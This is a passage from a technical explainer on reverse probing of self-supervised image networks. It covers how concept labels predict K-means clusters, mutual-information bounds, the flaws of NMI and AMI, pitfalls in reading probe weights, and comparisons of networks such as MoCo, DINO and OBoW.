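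The network needs local detail, but its accuracy depends little on where that detail appears in the image. Shuffling the 196 patches of a 224 × 224 pixel image destroys its layout, so that pieces of sky may end up between the wheels of a car, yet accuracy falls by no more than 1.9 points. Shuffling single pixels, which also destroys edges and textures, lowers accuracy to 52.2%.

The shuffling test makes it less likely that the gap between maps and presence bits comes mainly from the positions of objects within the frame. Areas and outlines are more likely causes. The presence bits from the two vocabularies gave the same accuracy, 52.4%, while the maps beat the boxes by 7.9 points, which also suggests that outlines help. But the test doesn't prove that layout is useless. A full-colour patch contains many clues, so the network can use others when one is lost. A segmentation map has fewer clues,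 so its layout may matter more. Self-supervised clusters may also use layout differently, since this network learned only to tell collections apart.

How much a kind of label adds also depends on the classifier's other inputs. Adding labelled boxes to shuffled pixels raised accuracy from 52.2% to 68.9%, but adding them to contours did not improve on the 73.1% that contours alone reached in that experiment.

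Contours predict the collection far better than presence bits do, but they supply no words for naming groups. The weights of the logistic regression can be read directly, and they show that traffic lights, clock towers and telephone poles point to YFCC, while dolls, vases and rings point to CC. Captions have no coordinates, yet they predict the collection better than the labelled boxes do, perhaps because a sentence can mention a count, a relation or a plain background. One generated caption reports at least thirteen elephants, some in the foreground and others further back, where a presence label would record only "elephant".

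### Adding size, count and position

Much of the lost information is easy to keep, because the experts already produce it. For each class, a researcher could add four bits to the one for presence: whether there is more than one object, whether the largest covers more than a quarter of the image, whether its centre is in the left half, and whether its centre is in the upper half. For the 600 classes of the Open Images detector, this would add 2,400 bits to each concept vector, or about 384 megabytes over ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. If the boxes had been saved, no expert would have to run again.

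The 2020 work on object halves is a precedent for using position, and there is also one for using size. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, Bau and colleagues tested whether a "window" unit could detect *large* windows, those covering more than 5% of the image. A threshold on the unit's highest activation detected them with 78.2% accuracy. The unit stayed inactive in some images with large windows, so other units probably help to draw them.

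Separate bits for size would also reduce the leakage that confidence scores cause, because a "large dog" bit would label the difference between close and distant dogs as one of size. A researcher could test whether size matters to a network by fitting the same linear model with and without the size bits and comparing the results on held-out images. Because both models are linear, the comparison avoids the main problem with the gap in the collection study.

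Relations are much harder to add. The 600 classes form 179,700 pairs, most of which hardly ever appear together, and "holding", "on" and "beside" would each need separate bits. Researchers can't identify these relations from boxes alone, as the annotations of nearby pairs in Open Images showed. They would need an expert trained on relations, with its own word list and errors, to distinguish the man holding the horn from the man beside it.

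## Predicting clusters from concept labels

A reverse probe predicts a photograph's cluster from its concept labels, without using the image or the network's feature vector. If it predicts the clusters of new photographs well, the experts' vocabulary covers much of what the photographs in each cluster have in common.

### How a reverse probe works

Laina and colleagues used the same procedure for every network:

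1. Run the network on ImageNet's training photographs and store the feature vectors. Rescale each number in the vector to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across all photographs.
2. Divide the vectors into K clusters with K-means. K was 1,000 in the main experiments.
3. Put 80% of each cluster's photographs in a training set and 20% in a test set. Set aside a fifth of the training set for checking progress.
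4. Train the linear model, with the concept vector as its input and the cluster number as the correct answer.
5. Measure how well the model predicts the clusters of the test photographs.

The linear model gives each cluster k a score:

sₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ yⱼ

Here yⱼ is 1 if concept j is present and 0 if not, wₖⱼ is the weight of concept j for cluster k, and bₖ is a starting value. Cluster k's score is the starting value plus the weights of all concepts in the photograph. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities, written q(k | y). Training adjusts the weights so that the correct clusters get high probabilities.

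With 1,343 expert labels, 1,000 ImageNet labels and 1,000 clusters, the model has about 2.3 million weights but is trained on only about 819,000 photographs. It could partly memorise these photographs, so the score has to come from the test set. A small penalty on large weights discourages memorising.

### The ordinary linear probe

An ordinary *linear probe* works in the opposite direction. It takes the feature vector and predicts one concept, such as whether the photograph shows a dog. Neuroscientists make the same distinction between encoding models, which predict brain activity from features of what a person sees, and decoding models, which predict those features from brain activity (*Encoding models for developmental cognitive computational neuroscience*). A reverse probe corresponds to an encoding model, with clusters in place of brain activity.

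Linear probes and reverse probes can give different results for the same concept. A linear probe may predict quite reliably from a network's features whether a photograph contains text. But if photographs with and without text end up in the same clusters, the "text" label will not help a reverse probe predict a photograph's cluster.

A reverse probe uses all 1,343 expert labels together and produces a single score. Linear probes would need a separate model for each label and would produce 1,343 accuracies. Laina and colleagues point out that there is no natural way to combine these accuracies into one score, because some concepts are much harder to predict than others. Linear probes could in principle test combinations such as "red apple", but most combinations are too rare to test.

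### From predictions to information

The score is an estimate of the mutual information between clusters and labels:

I(C; Y) = H(C) − H(C | Y)

C is the cluster, Y is the concept vector, and H(C | Y) is the uncertainty about the cluster that remains once the labels are known. The first term is H(C) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of photographs in cluster k. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

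The second term is harder to estimate because it depends on p(k | y), the true probability of each cluster for each possible concept vector, and most combinations of over a thousand labels occur once or never. The researcher therefore uses the probe's probabilities, q(k | y), instead. The average of −ln q(k | y) for the correct cluster over all test photographs is the *cross-entropy*.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how cross-entropy relates to the missing term. Their probes predict grammatical properties from a language model's features, but the algebra is the same. Writing E for an average over photographs,

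−E[ln q] = −E[ln p] + E[ln (p / q)]

The left side is the cross-entropy, and the first term on the right is H(C | Y). The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they are identical. Cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as H(C | Y), which gives

H(C) − cross-entropy ≤ I(C; Y)

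An imperfect probe therefore underestimates the information in the labels. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) credits this kind of bound to Barber and Agakov (2003).

The inequality holds on average, so a finite test set can give an estimate that is slightly too high. With 256,000 test photographs this hardly matters. If the values of −ln q had a standard deviation of 2 nats, the standard error of their average would be 0.004 nats. The estimate can also be negative if the probe is often confident and wrong, although mutual information cannot be. The bound can fail on the training photographs, because a probe that has memorised the answers can have a very low cross-entropy.

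### Four clusters and two attributes

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and the network puts each kind in its own cluster. Without labels, all four clusters are equally likely, so H(C) is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Colour and shape together identify the cluster, so the labels provide all 1.39 nats. Shape alone leaves two equally likely clusters and an uncertainty of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so it provides half of the information.

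A linear reverse probe can get very close to the full amount. Let each cluster have a weight of 4 for its own colour, 4 for its own shape and 0 for everything else. A red square then produces these results:

| Cluster | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red squares | 8 | 96.4% |
| Red circles | 4 | 1.8% |
| Blue squares | 4 | 1.8% |
| Blue circles | 0 | 0.03% |

The cross-entropy is −ln 0.964, or 0.04, and the estimated information is 1.35 nats. Weights of 6 would raise the estimate to 1.38. The estimate approaches ln 4 as the weights grow but never reaches it, so the penalty on large weights slightly lowers the score even when the labels explain the clusters perfectly.

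### Grouping red squares without encoding red

Laina and colleagues use these four clusters to argue that a network can group images by a combination of concepts without encoding each concept in a form that a linear probe can read. Suppose the feature vectors have only two numbers, and the clusters lie at the corners of a square:

| Cluster | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Red squares | 0 | 0 |
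| Blue squares | 0 | 1 |
| Blue circles | 1 | 0 |
| Red circles | 1 | 1 |

A linear probe can predict shape from the first number, but it cannot predict colour, because the two red clusters are at opposite corners and no straight line separates them from the two blue ones. In the example by Laina and colleagues, the colour probe is right only 50% of the time. A line that cuts off one corner would be right 75% of the time, but standard training minimises cross-entropy, which in this symmetrical arrangement is lowest when the weights are zero.

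K-means finds the four clusters easily, and a reverse probe given both labels predicts them almost perfectly. Laina and colleagues conclude that the network has learned "red square" but not "red" on its own.

That is true only of the information a linear model can use. The features still determine the colour, since an image is red whenever its two numbers are equal, and a probe with one more layer could learn this rule. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this difference precise by defining *usable information* as the reduction in uncertainty that the best predictor from a restricted family can achieve. For example, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but someone without the computing power to decrypt it can use almost none.

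*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) emphasises that usable information, unlike ordinary mutual information, depends on which variable is used to predict the other. In this example, linear models can extract 0 nats about colour from the features, but 1.39 nats about the cluster from the colour and shape labels.

A measure for comparing networks needs some restriction, because no calculation on an image can add information about its concepts. Without a restriction, the raw pixels would always score at least as well as any network's features. Laina and colleagues apply two: they reduce each feature vector to a cluster number, and they use a linear predictor.

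### Combinations that defeat a linear reverse probe

Laina and colleagues also state that reverse probing handles combinations of attributes naturally. This is true for the four separate clusters, because only a red square gets both of the red-square cluster's weights. But logistic regression fails if the network forms only two clusters, one with the red squares and blue circles and the other with the blue squares and red circles. It failed in the same way when two collections differed only in how they combined dogs and people. Colour and shape together still identify the cluster, providing ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about it.

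Let r be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and t be 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. The first cluster's score minus the second's must have the form b + ur + vt, for some numbers b, u and v. Correct predictions require the following:

| Image | Difference in scores | Must be |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | b + u + v | Positive |
| Blue circle | b | Positive |
| Red circle | b + u | Negative |
| Blue square | b + v | Negative |

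The differences for the red square and the blue circle add up to 2b + u + v, and so do the other two. One sum would have to be positive and the other negative, but they are equal, so no weights can work. The best linear probe does no better than guessing, so the estimated information is zero. A researcher could wrongly conclude that colour and shape are unrelated to the clusters, even though the two together determine the cluster completely. For the same reason, the linear probe in the previous example cannot predict colour from the features.

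This failure is less likely with many clusters. If the blue squares and red circles each had their own cluster, a linear reverse probe could predict all three clusters. It could give the mixed cluster a score of 0, the red circles w(r − t − ½) and the blue squares w(t − r − ½), where w is a large positive number. For red squares and blue circles, r and t are equal, so the other two scores are both −w/2 and the mixed cluster has the highest score. Red circles and blue squares each score w/2 for their own cluster, which is the highest of the three scores. With 1,000 clusters, the two-cluster problem probably affects only some pairs of neighbouring clusters, but the linear probe alone can't show how many.

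A high score on test photographs shows that the labels predict the clusters. Clusters can still be meaningful when the score is low, because the vocabulary may have no word for what the images share, the experts may have mislabelled them, or the probe may be too simple to use the labels. In Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, linear probes of a speech network always gave lower estimates than fine-tuning its later layers, so the probe's limits can matter in practice.

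Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. Laina and colleagues chose a linear probe to reduce overfitting and because they consider simplicity necessary for interpretation. They argue that, without any restriction, the best probe for a concept would take the raw image as input.

The argument is stronger for ordinary probes than for reverse ones. A large ordinary probe could learn to recognise dogs mostly by itself, so its success would reveal little about how the network organises its features. A reverse probe receives only concept labels, so a larger one can only combine them in more complicated ways. It might exploit patterns in the experts' errors, but a linear probe can do that too.

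The main drawback of a larger reverse probe is that its weights no longer provide a simple list of words for each cluster. Researchers could keep the linear probe for naming and train a small neural network on the same labels as a check. If the network's test cross-entropy is much lower than the linear probe's, some clusters depend on combinations of concepts that the linear probe misses. Researchers could also add a bit for every pair of concepts, but the 1,343 expert labels form 901,153 pairs.

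### The number and size of clusters

The choice of K affects the result even when the network and the labels stay the same. The table shows how well colour and shape predict the cluster under different clusterings of the same four kinds of image.

| Clusters | H(C) in nats | Information in nats | Share of H(C) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: squares and circles | 0.69 | 0.69 | 100% | 100% |
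| 4: one for each kind | 1.39 | 1.39 | 100% | 100% |
| 8: each kind split at random | 2.08 | 1.39 | 67% | 50% |
| 8: each kind split into large and small | 2.08 | 1.39 | 67% | 50% |

The last two rows are identical because the vocabulary has no label for size. The score cannot distinguish a meaningless split from a meaningful one that lacks a name. Adding a "large" label would raise the last row's information to 2.08 nats and its accuracy to 100%.

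Splitting a cluster never reduces the mutual information. Rerunning K-means with a larger K doesn't simply split the old clusters, but the estimates by Laina and colleagues still rose with K. If every image were its own cluster, the cluster would determine all the image's labels, so the mutual information would equal the entropy of the concept vectors for every network. A comparison between networks is therefore only meaningful if K is the same for all of them and well below the number of images.

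The exact value of K seems less important. Laina and colleagues tried six values from 500 to 3,000, and the ranking of the networks stayed mostly the same from 1,000 upwards, although BYOL did relatively better as K grew and PCL-v2 did relatively worse.

Unequal cluster sizes also change the scores. If the four clusters contain 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the images, H(C), the most information that labels can provide about the clusters, falls from 1.39 to 0.94 nats. But a probe that ignores the labels and always chooses the largest cluster is right 70% of the time. Dividing the information by H(C) corrects for both effects, because perfect labels then score 100% and uninformative ones score zero.

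### NMI, AMI and accuracy

Laina and colleagues report several measures for each network. *Top-1 accuracy*, the measure used in the ObjectNet test, is how often the probe's top prediction is correct. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how much the labels narrow down the choice when that prediction is wrong.

Suppose there are 1,000 clusters of equal size. Labels that always narrow the choice to two equally likely clusters provide 6.2 nats of information. Labels that identify the cluster exactly for half of the photographs and reveal nothing about the rest provide only 3.5 nats, although accuracy is about 50% in both cases. Choi and colleagues derived general limits on the information that a given accuracy implies. For 50% accuracy on these clusters, the estimated information could lie anywhere between −3.5 and 6.6 nats if the probe never gives the correct cluster a probability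 below one in a million.

*Normalised mutual information* (NMI) divides the mutual information by an entropy so that the maximum is 1. Laina and colleagues do not give their formula, but they seem to compare how the test photographs are grouped by actual cluster and by the probe's first choice. This would discard the probe's confidence, and the result would no longer be the cross-entropy bound.

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) argue in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* that NMI is a flawed way to compare two groupings. Its most common form divides by the average entropy of the two groupings, so the score depends partly on how varied the predictions are. Suppose a probe for the four equal clusters has only shape labels. If it always chooses "red square" for squares and "red circle" for circles, the NMI is 67%. If it picks the colour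 at random for each image, the NMI falls to 50%, although the accuracy and mutual information are unchanged. Jerdee and colleagues recommend dividing by the entropy of the true grouping alone, which gives 50% in both cases.

NMI is also above zero for random predictions, because some pairs of predicted and actual clusters overlap more than others by chance. With 1,000 equal clusters and 256,000 test photographs, there are a million possible pairs, or about four per photograph. Random predictions would give about 1.5 nats of apparent information and an NMI of about 22%.

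*Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) corrects for this by subtracting the value expected by chance:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (H̄ − E[I])

E[I] is the average mutual information after randomly reassigning the images while keeping the number and sizes of the groups, and H̄ is the average entropy of the two groupings. After this correction, random predictions score about zero. The published results suggest the correction is large. MoCo-v3's NMI of 71.5% and AMI of 64.5% imply that chance alone would give an NMI of about 20%, close to the figure for equal clusters.

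The correction matters most when K changes. When Laina and colleagues clustered MoCo-v2's features for photographs from Places-365, NMI barely changed between 500 and 1,000 clusters (54.4% and 54.8%), but AMI fell from 51.8% to 47.3% and accuracy from 41.2% to 34.1%. The NMI and AMI scores imply that the NMI expected by chance rose from about 5% to 14%, which hid the decline. *FastAMI* (2023) notes that AMI still favours groupings with more clusters when researchers compare them with one fixed reference. This matters less when K is the same for every network.

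### Reading the coefficients

The scores describe a whole clustering, so to name a particular cluster, a researcher has to look at the probe's weights, or coefficients. Laina and colleagues first trained a probe on the ImageNet labels alone and found pairs of clusters that it often confused. They then added a group of expert labels, selected pairs that the new probe confused much less, and showed the differences between the two clusters' weights as a word cloud. For example, two visually very different clusters both matched the ImageNet label "hockey puck", but labels such as "person" and "sports equipment" distinguished them.

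A softmax weight is meaningful only in comparison with the same label's weight for another cluster, because adding 10 to the weight of "person" for every cluster would change no prediction. If "person" has a weight of 3 for one cluster and 1 for another, its presence multiplies the odds of the first cluster against the second by e², or about 7.4, provided all other labels stay the same.

That last condition is a problem when concepts are correlated. Suppose the detector and the segmenter always detect dogs in the same images, and a cluster needs a total weight of 4 for "dog". Weights of 4 and 0 give the same predictions as 2 and 2. The penalty on large weights uses the sum of their squares, which is 16 for the first pair and 8 for the second, so training favours 2 and 2. A concept labelled by several experts will therefore appear as several medium-sized words in the cloud, while an equally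 important concept with only one label will appear as one large word.

A label can also get a large weight without being related to the cluster. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) calls such an input a *suppressor variable*. In its simplest example, one input equals the target minus an unrelated disturbance, and a second input equals the disturbance. The best linear model adds the two, so both get the same weight, although the second input is no help in predicting the target by itself.

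The same thing can happen with concept labels. Suppose a detector labels stuffed toy dogs "dog", and a collection contains equal numbers of these four kinds of photograph:

| Photograph | Cluster | "Dog" label | "Toy" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Live dog with a toy dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Toy dog only | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the photographs in each cluster contain a toy, so the "toy" label alone provides no information. The "dog" label alone provides 0.22 nats. Together they provide 0.35 nats, because the "dog" label is completely reliable when there is no toy. The probe gives "toy" a large negative weight for cluster 1, and a reader of the weights could easily conclude that this cluster contains fewer toys than the other.

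Two simple checks would reveal the mistake. The researcher can count how often each label occurs in the two clusters, and can measure how much a concept adds to the others by training the probe with and without it. Almudévar and Ortega define the second quantity as

I(Z → C | W) = H(C | W) − H(C | Z, W)

Z is the concept in question, W is the set of other labels, and both entropies are the lowest cross-entropies that the chosen type of probe can reach. The "toy" label provides no information alone but adds 0.13 nats to what "dog" provides. Duplicate labels may each be informative alone, but neither adds information once the other is known.

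Weights also don't show whether a cluster requires two concepts together. The words "red" and "square" can both have positive weights whether the cluster's images are all red and square or are red, square or both. The starting value distinguishes these cases, but a word cloud leaves it out. With weights of 4 for each word, a starting value of −6 makes the score positive only if both are present, while −2 makes it positive if either is. Before naming a cluster "red square", a researcher should therefore count how many of its images have both labels.

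## What the labels showed about self-supervised networks

Laina and colleagues used reverse probes to compare around thirty networks, nearly all of which had learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. For each network, they made five sets of 1,000 clusters and trained one probe per set, using the experts' labels and ImageNet's own. The table gives the average scores published in 2022 for some of these networks. It also gives each network's *linear accuracy*, which is how often a linear model correctly predicts an image's ImageNet label from its feature vector. This is the usual measure of self-supervised networks. An epoch is one pass through the training photographs.

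| Network | Design | Epochs | Linear accuracy (%) | NMI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | ResNet-50 | 200 | 60.6 | 55.9 |
| MoCo-v2 | ResNet-50 | 200 | 67.7 | 64.8 |
| PCL-v2 | ResNet-50 | 200 | 67.6 | 68.9 |
| OBoW | ResNet-50 | 200 | 73.8 | 71.5 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | ResNet-50 | 400 | 74.3 | 70.9 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | ResNet-50 | 800 | 75.2 | 69.4 |
| MoCo-v2 | ResNet-50 | 800 | 71.1 | 69.0 |
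| SwAV | ResNet-50 | 800 | 75.3 | 68.8 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 800 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| MoCo-v3 | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| Supervised | ResNet-50 | – | – | 83.2 |
| MoCo-v3 | ViT-Base | 300 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| DINO | ViT-Base | 800 | 78.2 | 81.5 |
| Supervised | ViT-Base | – | – | 94.4 |

### Where the ranking departs from linear accuracy

Networks with higher linear accuracy usually had clusters that were easier to predict, but there were clear exceptions. After 200 epochs, MoCo-v2 and PCL-v2 had almost the same linear accuracy, yet PCL-v2's NMI was 4.1 points higher. Among the self-supervised ResNet-50 networks with at least 73% linear accuracy, DINO and the longest-trained SwAV had the highest linear accuracy and the lowest NMI. Training DeepCluster-v2 for 800 epochs instead of 400 raised its linear accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered its NMI by 1.4.

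The two measures can disagree because a linear model can rely on a few useful numbers in the feature vector and ignore the rest. K-means gives all the numbers equal weight, so information that a linear model can easily use may have little effect on the clusters.

A network's NMI varied by only about 0.1 points between its five clusterings, so K-means alone does not explain a difference of 1.4 points. But Laina and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each version, and a second copy trained the same way might score differently. The ranking of the top networks also depends on the measure. OBoW was 0.05 points ahead of MoCo-v3 on NMI, while MoCo-v3 led the self-supervised ResNet-50 networks on AMI and top-1 accuracy.

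Changing the design of the network made a bigger difference. Using a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-50 raised DINO's linear accuracy by 2.9 points but its NMI by 12.7. Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, using human class labels instead of expert models. They clustered the features of several networks on 26 image collections and compared the clusters with the labels. DINO ranked first among the self-supervised vision transformers and last among the self-supervised ResNet-50s. They suspect that the transformer's attention mechanism lets DINO focus on the main subject of a picture by giving some patches more weight than others.

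### Human labels and expert labels

The supervised networks have an advantage in this comparison because they learned to predict ImageNet's labels. Their clusters therefore tend to follow those labels, which the probe also receives as input. Linear accuracy also measures agreement with ImageNet's labels, which may partly explain why it correlates with the probe's scores.

The supervised advantage may not extend to images very different from ImageNet's. Lowe and colleagues found that on collections similar to ImageNet, clusters from self-supervised networks matched human labels less well than clusters from supervised networks, by an average of 9.8 points of AMI, but matched them better by an average of 4.1 points on very different collections, such as satellite images and handwritten digits. Both averages leave out MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, which formed poor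 clusters on most collections.

Comparing results from different parts of the 2022 study can separate the experts' contribution from that of the human labels. The table gives the NMI for probes with only ImageNet's labels, only the experts' labels, or both. The ranges cover versions trained for different lengths of time because the study does not specify which version it used for the first two columns.

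| Network | ImageNet labels only | Expert labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 47.7 | – | 55.9 |
| MoCo-v2 | 57.4 | 60.1 | 64.8–69.0 |
| SwAV | 61.9 | 62.8 | 68.8–69.2 |
| SeLa-v2 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 70.0 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 64.3 | 63.3 | 69.4–70.9 |
| OBoW | 64.7 | 64.8 | 71.5 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.7 | – | 71.5 |

For most of these networks, the experts' labels predict the clusters about as well as ImageNet's human labels do. Using both raises OBoW's NMI by almost 7 points over either alone, so each set of labels contains information that the other lacks. The experts' labels add 8.2 points for MoCo-v1 but only 3.8 for MoCo-v3, whose clusters already follow ImageNet's classes more closely.

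Laina and colleagues also trained a linear model to predict ImageNet's own labels from the experts' labels. It was right for 46.8% of images, with an NMI of 64.2%. They cite this as evidence that the experts add information to ImageNet's labels, but it also provides a standard for judging the clusters. Probes with the same kind of input did about as well on the clusters of OBoW (46.9%) and SeLa-v2 (47.6%). The experts' vocabulary therefore describes these clusters about as well as it describes ImageNet's human-defined categories. Errors that the experts share with the networks may slightly inflate the clusters' scores.

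For MoCo-v1, object labels from COCO and Open Images provided about as much information about the clusters as ImageNet's labels. ImageNet's labels distinguish many breeds of dog, which the other labels mostly don't, so Laina and colleagues conclude that MoCo-v1's clusters probably don't follow such fine distinctions. Newer methods also have trouble with fine distinctions. When Lowe and colleagues clustered photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species, the clusters matched broad groups such as kingdoms well, but explained at most 10% of the uncertainty about species after correction for chance.

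### Gains from each group of concepts

To compare kinds of concept, Laina and colleagues started with a probe that used only ImageNet's labels and added one group of expert labels at a time. The table shows the change in NMI, in percentage points.

| Network | Objects | Scenes | Materials | Textures | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | +2.73 | +2.92 | +2.93 | +1.04 | +0.21 |
| MoCo-v2 | +2.43 | +2.09 | +2.03 | +0.43 | −0.24 |
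| SwAV | +2.42 | +1.92 | +2.01 | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| SeLa-v2 | +2.23 | +1.69 | +1.69 | +0.03 | −0.45 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | +2.17 | +1.54 | +1.70 | +0.12 | −0.35 |
| OBoW | +2.77 | +1.82 | +2.13 | +0.11 | −0.15 |
| MoCo-v3 | +1.51 | +0.32 | +0.21 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

For MoCo-v1, scene and material labels help the probe slightly more than object labels. But the probe already has the ImageNet label, which identifies the main object, so this difference does not mean that MoCo-v1's clusters depend more on scenes than on objects. The gain from "materials" may also largely reflect the setting, since most of that group's labels are COCO's background regions.

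The negative numbers cannot mean that an added concept removed information. If C is the cluster, Y the ImageNet label and Z the added texture labels, then

I(C; Y, Z) = I(C; Y) + I(C; Z | Y)

The last term is the information that the textures add once the ImageNet label is known. It can't be negative, because a probe could always give the textures weights of zero and make the same predictions as it would without them. MoCo-v3's loss of 0.36 points must therefore come from how the researchers estimated the score.

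One possible cause is overfitting, since the 58 texture and colour labels add 58,000 weights that can fit chance patterns in the training photographs. But the "other" group has only 13 labels and still causes losses for six of the seven networks, so the number of weights probably does not fully explain the losses.

Some of the loss may be an artifact of NMI, which can fall when a probe's predictions become more varied but no less accurate. For example, an uninformative sentiment label could split the predictions for one ImageNet class between two clusters.

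If estimation can lower a result by almost half a point, MoCo-v3's gains of 0.32 for scenes and 0.21 for materials are too small to interpret. The true gains could be close to zero or noticeably larger. To find out, researchers could shuffle the scene labels between photographs and train the probe again. Shuffling would keep the number and frequency of the labels but remove their real information, so the difference between the two probes would better estimate what scenes add.

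Laina and colleagues conclude that MoCo-v3's features share very little information with concepts other than ImageNet's. The small gains don't support this, because a scene label that duplicates an ImageNet label, such as "volcano", can be informative about a cluster and still add nothing to the ImageNet label. MoCo-v3's gains from each group of concepts separately also total only 1.3 points, while all the experts together add 3.8. Combinations of concepts from different groups may explain the difference, or the two experiments may have used different settings.

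### Pairs of clusters that experts told apart

The study also includes pairs of clusters with the same or similar ImageNet labels, such as the French horns with and without people. Scene labels separate volcanoes from mountains with creeks, and flying birds from perched ones. Other pairs show wolves or orcas in different surroundings, or the inside and outside of a building. Material labels such as "skin" help identify pictures containing hands. Texture labels help separate cut fruit from whole fruit, and peacocks with open tails from those with closed tails.

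These examples show that some clusters follow real differences that ImageNet doesn't record, but not how common such clusters are. Each network's 1,000 clusters form 499,500 possible pairs, and Laina and colleagues chose the examples from pairs that the probe confused much less after they added a group of expert labels, so the labels were bound to help in every example. The researchers do not report how many confused pairs stayed confused.

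A random sample of the pairs that the ImageNet-only probe confused would give a fairer picture. Researchers could report the share of these pairs that each group of concepts helped to separate, then ask people whether the suggested words described the difference. The 2020 experiments by Laina and colleagues were stronger in this respect because they sampled clusters from every band of purity before testing them with people.

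The 2022 study concludes from its examples and the gains by concept group that self-supervised networks rely significantly on context. Lowe and colleagues tested this more directly by clustering pictures that combined the object from one photograph with the background of another. The table shows how well the clusters matched the object's class, out of nine broad classes, measured by AMI in per cent.

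| Network | Background from the same class | Background from a random photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 71 | 60 |
| MoCo-v3 ResNet-50 | 60 | 48 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 59 | 43 |
| VICReg ResNet-50 | 58 | 40 |
| Supervised ViT-Base | 66 | 51 |
| MoCo-v3 ViT-Base | 65 | 44 |
| DINO ViT-Base | 73 | 61 |

A mismatched background hurt the self-supervised networks more than their supervised counterparts, except for the DINO transformer. Yet when only the background was visible, the supervised networks' clusters matched the classes at least as well as the self-supervised networks' clusters did. Lowe and colleagues suggest that supervised networks also encode the background but are better at prioritizing the object. Self-supervised training is often designed to give every image its own vector, so both object and background affect the result.

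### Transfer to photographs of places

Laina and colleagues repeated the test on Places-365 for four networks trained on ImageNet, using the human scene labels from Places-365 instead of ImageNet's labels. With 1,000 clusters, the NMI was 58.3% for DeepCluster-v2, 58.0% for SwAV, 56.7% for SeLa-v2 and 54.8% for MoCo-v2.

They conclude that the ranking generally holds, although SwAV and SeLa-v2 changed places. The test gives limited support for the full ranking because it left out OBoW and MoCo-v3, the two leaders on ImageNet, and three of its four networks used clustering during training. It does suggest that those three networks' lead over MoCo-v2 isn't due only to ImageNet's photographs and labels.

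### Whether K-means favours clustering methods

SeLa, PCL, DeepCluster-v2 and OBoW all sort images or parts of images into groups during training, and they generally scored higher on NMI than other networks with similar linear accuracy. A test based on K-means might favour them because they have learned to form compact groups, even if those groups are no more meaningful.

Laina and colleagues raise this objection and give three replies. First, the two top networks, MoCo-v3 and OBoW, use other training methods. Second, the clustering methods differ from the K-means procedure in the test; SeLa, for example, makes groups of roughly equal size. Third, SeLa and DeepCluster-v2 learned with 3,000 groups, so there is no reason to expect their features to suit every number of clusters.

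The first reply is weaker than it looks, because the same study lists OBoW among the methods that use clustering. MoCo-v3 is a real counterexample, though it trained for five times as many epochs as OBoW. Results lower in the ranking also support the reply, since SwAV uses clustering during training but had a lower NMI than BYOL and Barlow Twins, which don't. Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, found that self-supervised training in general tends to group images by meaning. They attribute this mainly to the regularisation term, a part of the training objective that typically stops all images from getting the same vector.

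The third reply also has some support. At 3,000 clusters, the leading networks' scores moved closer together and BYOL caught up with them. If the test favoured networks trained with the same number of groups as the test, SeLa-v2 and DeepCluster-v2 should have pulled ahead.

The choice of clustering algorithm can affect the NMI score. For SeLa-v1, K-means clusters scored 64.7%, compared with 62.0% for the groups the network had formed itself. For SCAN, which adds a learned clustering step to features from MoCo, the network's own groups scored higher, at 73.8% compared with 69.0% for K-means. These differences are about as large as the range among the strongest self-supervised ResNet-50 networks, from 68.7% to 71.5%, so another algorithm could change the ranking of those networks.

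Lowe and colleagues found similar trends across networks whether they used K-means or any of four other clustering algorithms. This is reassuring, but they did not test SeLa, PCL, DeepCluster-v2 or OBoW. Repeating the 2022 test on those networks with another algorithm would answer the objection more directly.

### Newer networks

No published study appears to apply this reverse probe to DINOv2, DINOv3 or any other recent network. In 2025, Siméoni and colleagues chose DINOv2, Web-DINO and Franca as the strongest self-supervised networks to compare with DINOv3, and none of the three is in the 2022 ranking. Other methods give some idea of what a new test might find.

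Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, used K-means to cluster computer-generated scenes whose grouping criteria were known in advance. Each scene contained one to ten objects, all with the same shape, texture and colour, and each of these properties had ten possible values. The researchers chose the properties independently of one another. They then found the best one-to-one match between the clusters and the values of each property. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

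| Network | Shape (%) | Texture (%) | Colour (%) | Count (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 65.5 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 18.9 |
| MoCo-v2 | 77.5 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 18.8 |
| DINO | 86.2 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| DINOv2 | 98.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
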